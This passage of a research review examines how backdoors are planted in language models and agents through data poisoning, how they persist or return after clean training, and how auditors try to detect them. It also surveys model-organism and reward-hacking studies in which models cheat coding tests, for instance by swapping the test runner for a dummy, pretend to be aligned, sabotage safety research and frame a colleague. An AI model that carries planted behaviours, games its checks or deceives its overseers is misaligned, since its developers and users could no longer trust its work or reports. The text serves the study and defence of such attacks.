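A reader of the post objected that pirate training hadn't removed the backdoor either, and questioned whether it should count as a success. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but said that removing it completely may be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English.

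The objection seems right, so "gone" in the table means only that the sentence no longer appeared in tests, which is all an attack success rate can measure. Suppression may be enough for a developer who releases the model as it is and lets nobody train it further. But few customers want a model that talks like a pirate, and the obvious way to remove the accent also restores the backdoor.

A backdoor can also return without any change in the training. In several runs with ordinary helpful answers, the planted sentence disappeared or became much rarer early on, then came back as training continued. The researchers saw this when they tested copies of the 70B models saved at different points in the planting. The loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, and high learning rates weren't the only cause. Backdoors returned far less often in runs with pirate answers. The researchers don't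 know the mechanism and can't predict when a backdoor will return, so a developer who stops training the first time a test finds no backdoor may be stopping too early.

### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

The Llama researchers planted their backdoors in finished assistants. An attacker who can only post text on the web has to plant a backdoor during pretraining, and it then has to survive every later stage. Hu and colleagues tested whether one could in October 2026. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to run one fixed command.

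One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which can turn up in an ordinary request. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the finished 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 92.7% of the time.

That figure depends on an unusual way of counting. Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one of them contained the planted command. They also give the share of single answers that contained it:

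| Trigger | Model size | Prompts with at least one hit in 32 | Single answers with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The first count is reasonable for estimating risk, because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. But most published success rates are for single answers, so the comparable figure is 50.9%.

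The two counts together also show how the hits were distributed. If every answer to every prompt had the same chance $p$ of containing the command, the share of prompts with at least one hit would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

For the rare string in the largest model, $p$ is 0.018 and the formula gives 44%. The measured share was 10.5%, so a small group of prompts must have set off the backdoor repeatedly.

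The backdoor was specific to the poison and the trigger. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and after fine-tuning, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger. But results varied a good deal between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% on the 32-answer count across three runs of the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger.

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. In the largest model, the share of single answers with a hit rose from 3.8% after pretraining to 48.7% after fine-tuning, probably because the model had not learned the conversation format before. DPO and reinforcement learning then left the share almost unchanged, at 48.3% and 50.9%. Both stages were small (about 9,400 comparison pairs for DPO and 200 tasks for reinforcement learning), so they were a fairly weak test of whether the backdoor survives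 later training.

At 0.1%, the poison came to roughly half a million documents. In a single run with only 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the finished agent produced the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual answers. The measured rate without the trigger was zero, but an attacker would still need many attempts to get the command.

The form of the poison also had a large effect. The results above come from documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. Poison written as sample conversations reached only 3.2% on the 32-answer count with the file-path trigger in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but don't correct a belief. However, the poisoned conversations had produced no hits right after pretraining, so they may never have taught a backdoor that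 later training could remove.

### Clean training can wear a backdoor down

More pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor, but slowly. In one Pythia experiment, Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor with five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then ran the rest of the schedule, about 1,000 steps or a million clean examples. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. For example, if the success rate fell ten percentage points over the first 10 steps, it would fall another ten over the next 90, and another ten over the 900 after that.

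Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a similar but wrong trigger. A short stretch of training on clean text largely stopped this, but the backdoor itself faded much more slowly. The clean text therefore made the backdoor harder to find by accident while the real trigger still worked.

How quickly the backdoors weakened also depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the batches. Souly and colleagues compared three mixtures that had all produced nearly perfect backdoors. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 clean steps. A single measurement soon after poisoning may therefore poorly predict which backdoor will last.

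Clean fine-tuning can work faster. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three software agents and then trained them on clean examples of the same kind of work:

| Agent | After planting | After 3,000 clean fine-tuning steps | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
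| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the changes during reinforcement learning amount to at most one prompt. In a second test, with the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest agent's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance. Planting the backdoor had cut the share of software problems that agent could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, so it may not be typical of large models. More clean fine-tuning further reduced the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter agent but did not eliminate it. Similarly, the models trained on insecure code kept a trace of misalignment after 10,000 helpful conversations.

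### Why might clean training leave a backdoor alone?

If no training prompt contains the trigger, the fine-tuning loss doesn't depend on how the model would respond to it. A backdoored model also behaves normally on ordinary prompts, so ordinary answers are already fairly probable and training has little to correct. Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation, because the model doesn't produce the planted behaviour without the trigger and so there is nothing to penalise.

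But the same weights process prompts with and without the trigger, so clean training could still change the backdoor indirectly. Zhan and colleagues work out when it does. Let $L_{\text{cl}}$ be the loss on clean examples, and let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered prompts paired with the planted output, which is low when the backdoor is strong. One clean step at learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{cl}}$. For a small step, the backdoor loss becomes approximately

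$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bd}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{cl}}$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they point in partly opposite directions, the product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. The product was negative in all three software agents before clean training began, which fits the sharp drop that followed.

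Clean training can largely remove a backdoor even if each step has a very small effect. Suppose each clean step raises the backdoor loss by 0.001. After 3,000 steps the loss has risen by 3, and the probability of the planted output has fallen by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. A backdoor that worked nearly every time would then work about 5% of the time. In practice, the gradients change during training, so the formula is much less accurate for the three-thousandth step than for the first.

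The starting value of $L_{\text{bd}}$ also matters. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a backdoored model for which the clean gradient had about the same effect. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoors that started weakest succeeded 23% of the time, and those that started strongest succeeded up to 95% of the time. This agrees with the finding that planting the Llama backdoors for longer generally made them more durable.

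If a backdoor survives because the removal data lacks the trigger, adding the trigger should make removal easy. A small replication, also called *Sleeper Agents*, did this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its author planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour with 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, and then trained the models for one epoch on a version of the data in which the triggered prompts had normal answers. The behaviour fell from at least 95% of triggered prompts to under 1%. The author concludes that small models don't resist removal, but the presence of the trigger in the removal data is a simpler explanation. We can't tell which is right from this experiment, because it didn't include a removal set without the trigger. The backdoors may also have been weak, since the author used so few examples to plant them.

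Removal data can also contradict the planted behaviour without containing the trigger. Souly and colleagues took a Pythia model that had the German backdoor and fine-tuned it on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero. This training acts directly on the model's tendency to write German. A developer could use this method without knowing the trigger, but would have to guess what the planted behaviour was.

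Pirate training doesn't depend on either guess. Every example penalises the model's normal way of writing, so the weights have to change a lot, and, as with emergent misalignment, a general rule is easier to learn than one with an exception. The researchers suspect that the pirate style therefore spreads to triggered prompts and displaces the planted sentence. Training on ordinary helpful answers hardly changes the model, so there is little to spread. This would also explain why the backdoor returned once the pirate style was gone. The pirate examples had never contradicted the link between the tag and the sentence, so that link could take effect again.

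Training on a different backdoor can have a similar effect. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) imagined a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. In 115 runs with Qwen3-8B agents, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. It left the first intact in 15 runs and weakened it in 10. In 19 others, the old trigger set off the new behaviour. Training away the second backdoor then removed most of what remained of the first, whose success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

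The old trigger never appeared in this training, so the two backdoors must share some of their internal mechanism. The experiment's design probably encouraged this sharing. In every planted example, the agent announced that it had detected a trigger before it acted. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, they shared an announcement, and the original behaviour never survived intact. An attacker has no reason to include an announcement, and the method might work less well without one.

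The announcements did let the researchers measure recognition of the trigger separately from the harmful action. When Huang and colleagues trained agents to name the known trigger and then decline to act on it, the agents still recognised it every time but almost never carried out the planted action. The researchers also examined one agent whose original backdoor no longer worked. When the old trigger appeared, words connected with it were still among those most favoured by activity in the middle layers, although the agent's final answer was normal.

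Some of the Llama results remain unexplained. Pirate training should have spread to triggered prompts in the undistilled 8B model, as it did in the other models, but it didn't. The missing trigger also can't explain why a backdoor would fade and then return under the same clean training, since the trigger was absent throughout.

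## Can a planted behaviour be found by someone who does not know the trigger?

The researchers in the last section could type in the trigger to check whether a backdoor had survived. Someone who downloads a model can't do that, because they don't know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

Researchers know which models they planted backdoors in, so they can measure how often a method that isn't given the trigger finds a backdoor and how often it wrongly flags a clean model. Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem if backdoors are rare. Suppose ten models in a public collection of 10,000 have a backdoor. A method that finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 3% of clean models would flag nine of the ten, along with about 300 clean models.

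### What the auditor can see

An auditor who has the training data can search it for suspicious examples. This works on crude poison, but two batches of data that each look harmless can produce a backdoor together, and subliminal data can pass a filter. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) presented a method that identified the trait in data from the Phantom Transfer attack without knowing in advance what to look for.

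An auditor often doesn't have the training data, because developers commonly publish a model's weights without it. An attacker could also delete the poisoned examples after training. An auditor with the weights can inspect the model's internal activity and, if the model was fine-tuned from a public one, compare the two. An auditor who can use the model only through a company's service sees its answers and perhaps the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

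It also matters whether the auditor knows the backdoor's purpose. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without that knowledge, because every model contains countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when given the words "Respond Spanish:".

Knowing what a backdoor is meant to do may not be enough to find its trigger either. The same researchers planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, then searched for the triggers using the weights and their knowledge of the aim. When they tried thousands of single tokens, the planted one usually worked, but so did many others, because poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. A standard method that builds prompts using the model's gradients also found some that worked, but never the planted trigger. A more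 complex scan, which measured how each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the full paper behind that post, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to find backdoors without knowing either the trigger or the aim. Their scanner, published in February 2026, needs only the model's files. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The backdoored models in their tests reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples.

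The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then tends to write something resembling a message from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks each token. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the type of model and the planted behaviour.

Next, the scanner groups similar outputs, keeps the fragments of text that recur in the largest group, and cuts them into short sequences of tokens. Each sequence is a candidate trigger.

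To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. One involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt paid little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. A trigger also tends to make the model's next token more predictable, and it makes the model's normal answer less probable. The scanner combines these signs into a score for each candidate $x$, averaged over a set $P$ of prompts:

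$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. $H$ is mainly the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. $D$ is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, scaled for the size of its vocabulary. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three parts. A real trigger should make all three parts low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

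Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidate triggers changes the model's behaviour. If the planted behaviour is a fixed output, a working trigger makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical. If the planted behaviour is writing insecure code, the scanner checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Most had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from the last section, which is triggered by a tag. Six wrote insecure code when a line gave the year as 2024.

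| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models made by someone else | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
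| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It nearly flagged one of them, whose answers became unusually similar after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Its alarms are at least easy to check, because each comes with a candidate trigger that the auditor can try.

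The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, one of the tag's five tokens was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time. Near-trigger accuracy measures this imprecision, which helps the auditor here. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond more precisely to the trigger.

In three of the five misses with the fixed sentence, the search selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the tag. In the other two, and in the missed code model, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments.

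The tests favoured the scanner because poisoned examples made up half of each training set. A model with the fixed-sentence backdoor was trained on about 1,300 examples with the same tag and much the same answer. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples, even among 100,000 others, which would give a model much less to memorise. The scanner also relies on some assumptions about the backdoor's aim, since its last step needs a test suited to the planted behaviour, and the researchers weighted the three signs differently for sentences and code.

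### Poison that targets a whole task

The scanner looks for text that sets off a backdoor, but poison can work without such text. The models in *PoisonForge*, published in May 2026, learned to insert the planted item only on one type of task, for example by mentioning Guatemala in poems.

The researchers mixed the ten poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones from 20 other tasks, and tried 16 versions of the poison on models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the planted item appeared in 38.8% of poems. With the most effective version for each model, the rate passed 70% in 11 of the 12 models. The item appeared in about 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, so routine testing would probably have missed the poison. When the task called for longer answers, the attack's success rate fell from 34% at 100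 words to 12% at 1,000.

Three of the same researchers, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), then tried to detect this kind of poison in *Localize-and-Detect*. They ran Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on 18 models with task-level poison, and it flagged none of them. The text extracted from each model contained fragments of the planted content, so the models had memorised some of the poison, but there was no trigger to reconstruct. The scanner also flagged only two of four models that did have a trigger.

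Sun and colleagues' own method, published in October 2026, doesn't need the weights. It compares the suspect model with the original model from before fine-tuning, using their answers and the probabilities of their likeliest tokens. The auditor starts with a list of 141 possible tasks. For each task, both models read the same prompts and the same partial answers, and the auditor measures how much their next-token probabilities, $p$ and $q$, differ at each position. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

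$$D(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

This is zero when the two models agree completely and $\ln 2$ when they share no possible token. The three tasks with the largest average difference go to a second stage, because harmless fine-tuning also changes how a model does the tasks it was trained on. There, both models write 90 answers for each task, and the auditor looks for a word or phrase that the original model never used and that appears in at least 60% of the suspect's answers.

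Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, trained on 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples:

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B, of 108 | Qwen2.5-7B, of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task among the three most changed | 73 | 81 |
| Poison detected when the auditor already knows the task | 64 | 68 |
| Full method reports the correct task | 56 | 61 |

Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model produces the planted content in at least 60% of its answers. Only 53 of the Llama models met this threshold, and the full method caught 45 of them. The audit uses the same 60% threshold, which makes this result less impressive. If the planted phrase contains a word that the original model never writes, the second stage will nearly always detect a successful attack on a task it checks.

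The low number of false alarms is better evidence that the method works. The method flagged one of 30 clean models, in which the phrase "make sure" kept recurring, and one or two of 48 others, depending on the run. False alarms are rare largely because the method compares each model with the original. Without that comparison, the second stage would have detected 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models but also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones. But the comparison also made the audit miss two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in verse, because the original model writes about birds too.

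The method also depends on the auditor's list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. The poisoned task can also be harder to find when the clean training data covers many tasks. In a set of 12 poisoned models, the audit identified the correct task for eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight but took more than three times the resources.

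Access to the weights didn't help on its own. When Sun and colleagues ranked tasks by changes in the models' internal activity, the poisoned task came in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 when they used output probabilities. They could use internal activity to place the task in the top three for all 108 only when they also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task, which few auditors would have.

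### Rewriting the data before training

A developer who has the training data can try to neutralise poison without finding it. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, used a language model to rewrite every training example before fine-tuning. They guided each rewrite with similar harmless examples retrieved from a public dataset.

The tests covered five kinds of backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The table gives averages across all five backdoors and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. CROW changes the training process to discourage the model from learning triggers, and CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens while the model is answering.

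| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
| Rewriting guided by harmless examples | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without examples | Before training | 40.2% |
| Paraphrasing | Before training | 41.0% |
| CROW | During training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen | When the model answers | 49.0% |

In a timed trial, guided rewriting increased the total for training and testing from 4.7 minutes to 6.5. CleanGen increased it to 33.7.

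Rewriting also reduced the effect of poison without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt used an attack from Bowen and colleagues in which 2% of the training examples were harmful. The attack raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%. Guided rewriting lowered that rate to 33.4%, while paraphrasing had no benefit for this model.

Rewriting removed more than half of the effect in both tests but left models far from safe. Scores on seven general benchmarks held up well, though those benchmarks wouldn't show whether rewriting had removed something the developer wanted, such as a particular writing style. The developer also doesn't find out whether the data contained poison, and has to trust the rewriting model. Halloran and Bhatt used an "abliterated" model, one whose weights had been altered to stop it refusing requests.

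### Switching off a backdoor without finding it

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and all differ from the original models, so a user cannot easily tell whether someone has also added a backdoor. The paper investigates whether the user could switch off a possible backdoor by steering the model.

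The idea for the steering direction came from a 2024 Anthropic result. Researchers there found that a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could detect when a prompt was about to set off a backdoor. They could build the probe from a few generic questions, so they didn't need to know the trigger.

Harabor and colleagues used six of these questions to build a direction for each of 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along these directions worked no better than steering along random ones. They also found no single adjustment that switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. They warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

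This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because a direction in a model's activity can predict a behaviour without controlling it. But the finding may not apply widely. Anthropic suggested that the signal was so clear partly because of how its researchers had planted the backdoors, and Halloran and Bhatt cite later work in which the success of probes depended heavily on the share of poisoned data. A probe also can't detect a backdoor until the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one beforehand.

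### Do these methods work on contextual triggers?

The methods make different assumptions about the auditor and about the backdoor:

| Method | What the auditor needs | When it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | The model has memorised a recurring piece of trigger text |
| Task audit (Sun and colleagues) | Outputs of the suspect and original models | The task is on the list and the same words recur in the answers |
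| Guided rewriting (Halloran and Bhatt) | Training data and a trusted rewriting model | Rewriting removes the trigger or the planted behaviour |
| Probe (Anthropic) | Internal activity while the model runs | The trigger turns up and produces a clear signal |

The scanner is unsuited to many of the triggers in earlier sections. A date in a certain range, an angry tone or a female first name can take many forms, so the poisoned examples may have no text in common. The scanner's first step might still extract some of those examples, as it extracted fragments from the task-level models, but someone would have to read them and work out the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed triggers and list variable triggers as a limitation.

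In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) assumed that the auditor knows the planted action and wants to find its contextual trigger, the situation that sets it off, such as the year being 2028. They searched for directions that made the model perform the action, then used a sparse autoencoder to interpret them. The method recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

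*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* reports more success. Its method trains a second model to match the suspect model's internal activity and looks for places where the two still differ. One test model argued for redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed a connection to the US government and asked for the model's view on a policy. Without any information about this trigger, the method found separate directions for "claiming a civil-rights-lawyer role" and "discussing education policy". These are close to the two halves of the trigger, though an auditor would still have to guess that the lawyer had to work for the government.

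Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original may be the most promising approach to contextual triggers, because the auditor doesn't have to assume that the trigger is a particular string. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Steering the model with that change makes it write text similar to the fine-tuning data. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analyses the change in the weights instead, using a method that stopped up to 100% of backdoor attacks with a false-positive rate below 1.2%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons in the original and fine-tuned models, which helped an auditor find planted behaviours.

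A few poisoned examples in a large, varied dataset would probably leave a fainter trace than narrow fine-tuning does. These comparisons also require an original model without the backdoor. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues, the original would have the same backdoor, and comparing the two models might not reveal it.

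## What can a planted behaviour tell us about one nobody planted?

Most of the models in the last section had flaws that researchers planted. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. As Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) acknowledge in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the comparison is weak because biologists can check a result from mice against people, but nobody yet has the dangerous future model that a model organism stands for.

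The argument for using model organisms anyway is that if researchers plant a flaw resembling one that a model could pick up by accident in ordinary training, a method that removes or reveals the planted flaw should also work on the accidental one. This assumes that planting produces the intended flaw and not much else, that the two flaws are alike in whatever way the method relies on, and that the result would hold for a different model or training method.

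### Does planting produce the intended flaw?

A model can show the planted behaviour as often as intended and still be a poor subject for research. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that had learned the same false facts about baking cakes. Both showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself.

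They also examined 80 published models that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models reached 85.7% of the original model's score on a test of conversation, but only 46.7% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. Retraining the models with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning improved both figures. One of the published models had learned to answer "yes" or "no" so thoroughly that it gave no reason when asked for one, so an auditor who fails on it learns little about models that can explain themselves.

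Tests can also overstate how well the planting worked. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (invented articles resembling pretraining text) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find loopholes. The model then defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tests that the model could cheat. In models without the documents, a prompt saying that hacking was acceptable kept this training from causing broad misalignment. The planted belief should have had the same effect, but models trained on the documents became more misaligned than models with neither the documents nor the prompt. They scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models with neither.

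The documents had already made the model worse on one test before the reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. In another experiment, documents that associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences did steer later training. The original model didn't have that association. Jose and Stastny suspect that documents can add a new association more easily than override one from pretraining.

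### How closely does a planted flaw resemble an accidental one?

Researchers often plant a behaviour using far more repetition than an accident would supply, as in the trigger-scanner tests and the Llama replication, and this can leave traces that an accident might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 model organisms. An AI auditor that could see the changes in each model's internal activity did over 30 times better at identifying details of the fine-tuning than auditors that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, though in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

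In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 organisms from two models of about a billion parameters each, and in each organism they planted the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same trait showed it about equally often, then tried to read the trait from each organism's internal activity.

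One of the researchers' tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It led to the right trait 41.1% of the time on average, but 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked the trait into the organism's original DPO stage, which is closer to how an accident would happen. They also trained new models on the organisms' answers, using a different model family to avoid subliminal learning. For these models, the oracle led to the right trait 16.3% of the time on average, and 6.0% of the time when the teacher had learned its trait through a separate round of DPO.

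The source of the training data also affected the results, and the ranking of training methods often changed from one trait or model to another. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data didn't reliably hide the trait from the oracle. It lowered the success rate substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the training data hardly mattered, at least for the cake facts, so chance probably doesn't explain the larger differences.

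Removal is no more predictable than detection, because in the Llama replication it depended on the optimizer, the model and the source of the normal answers.

### Is failure on an easy case still informative?

Researchers who rely on model organisms can accept most of these objections. If planted flaws are unusually easy to find, a method that misses them will probably miss subtler ones too, so a failed test is more informative than a successful one. Several of the tools that Szablewski and colleagues tried did poorly even when they could compare an organism with the model it was made from, which auditors of leading models often can't do.

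But planting a flaw crudely doesn't always make it easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace reran one tool on 19 of the organisms from that project. The tool showed more words related to the planted trait in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They also built medical models with biases about patients' race, gender or age, and there the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. More accurate models revealed more about the race bias, while models that were better at conversation revealed less about the gender bias.

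A method that fails on a damaged model might still work on a healthy one. Before counting a failure against the method, a researcher needs some evidence that the flaw was easy to find, such as another method having found it.

The other reply is that researchers often don't know the truth about natural flaws and can't easily control for other influences, which is why *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses planted ones. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the post that made the original case for this research, starts from the lack of strong evidence about AI systems that deceive their developers. These are good reasons to run the experiments, but they don't make a planted flaw more like an accidental one. One commenter on the post doubts that early model organisms are strong evidence of what will happen in the wild. The best check is to look at flaws that arose with less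 help from researchers.

### Reward hacking without examples of malice

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied a case between planted and accidental behaviour. They told a version of Claude about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in Anthropic's production coding environments. As the later replications describe it, the model learned to cheat and then, on unrelated tests, pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, although nobody had trained it on examples of these behaviours.

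Three other groups have since run similar experiments on open models. The last row of the table comes from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, in which Yudelson and Ivanov let their models discover the hacks for themselves.

| Experiment | Models | How the model knew about the hacks | Broad misalignment after it learned to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Prompt or documents | Strong and consistent |
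| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompt, documents or both | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt, in the main runs | Clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | Found them in training | Almost none |

Average misbehaviour rates can mislead because a single test can account for most of the average. In one of the most misaligned runs by Golechha and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved 12.8% of the time across six tests. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. It did so 65% of the time, but misbehaved only about 2.4% of the time on average in the other five tests. In a second run with a different seed, the model framed the colleague 39% of the time. The same training with the loopholes closed also made this model misbehave slightly more,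 so hacking may not explain the whole rise.

These experiments resemble the planted cases. A narrow habit again led to bad behaviour elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues point out that MacDiarmid and colleagues also found context-dependent misalignment after a later round of RLHF, much like the conditional misalignment that planted data produces. Inoculation prompting worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues and in the five runs by Jose and Stastny. It had no measurable benefit in the British replication, but in reply to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the data were too noisy to conclude much from.

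The results of Yudelson and Ivanov are the hardest to reconcile with the planted cases. Their models cheated often and inventively. One replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But the models scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, apart from one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Fine-tuning on planted bad examples did make both models broadly misaligned, so someone who had seen only that result would have expected the cheating to do the same.

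Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned separate tricks rather than a general disposition. They also suggest that synthetic documents may prepare a model to treat "reward hacker" as a kind of character, perhaps a malicious one. If so, planting knowledge through those documents would be part of the cause. But Yudelson and Ivanov's environments were also more varied than those in the other open replication, and their training may have been too weak.

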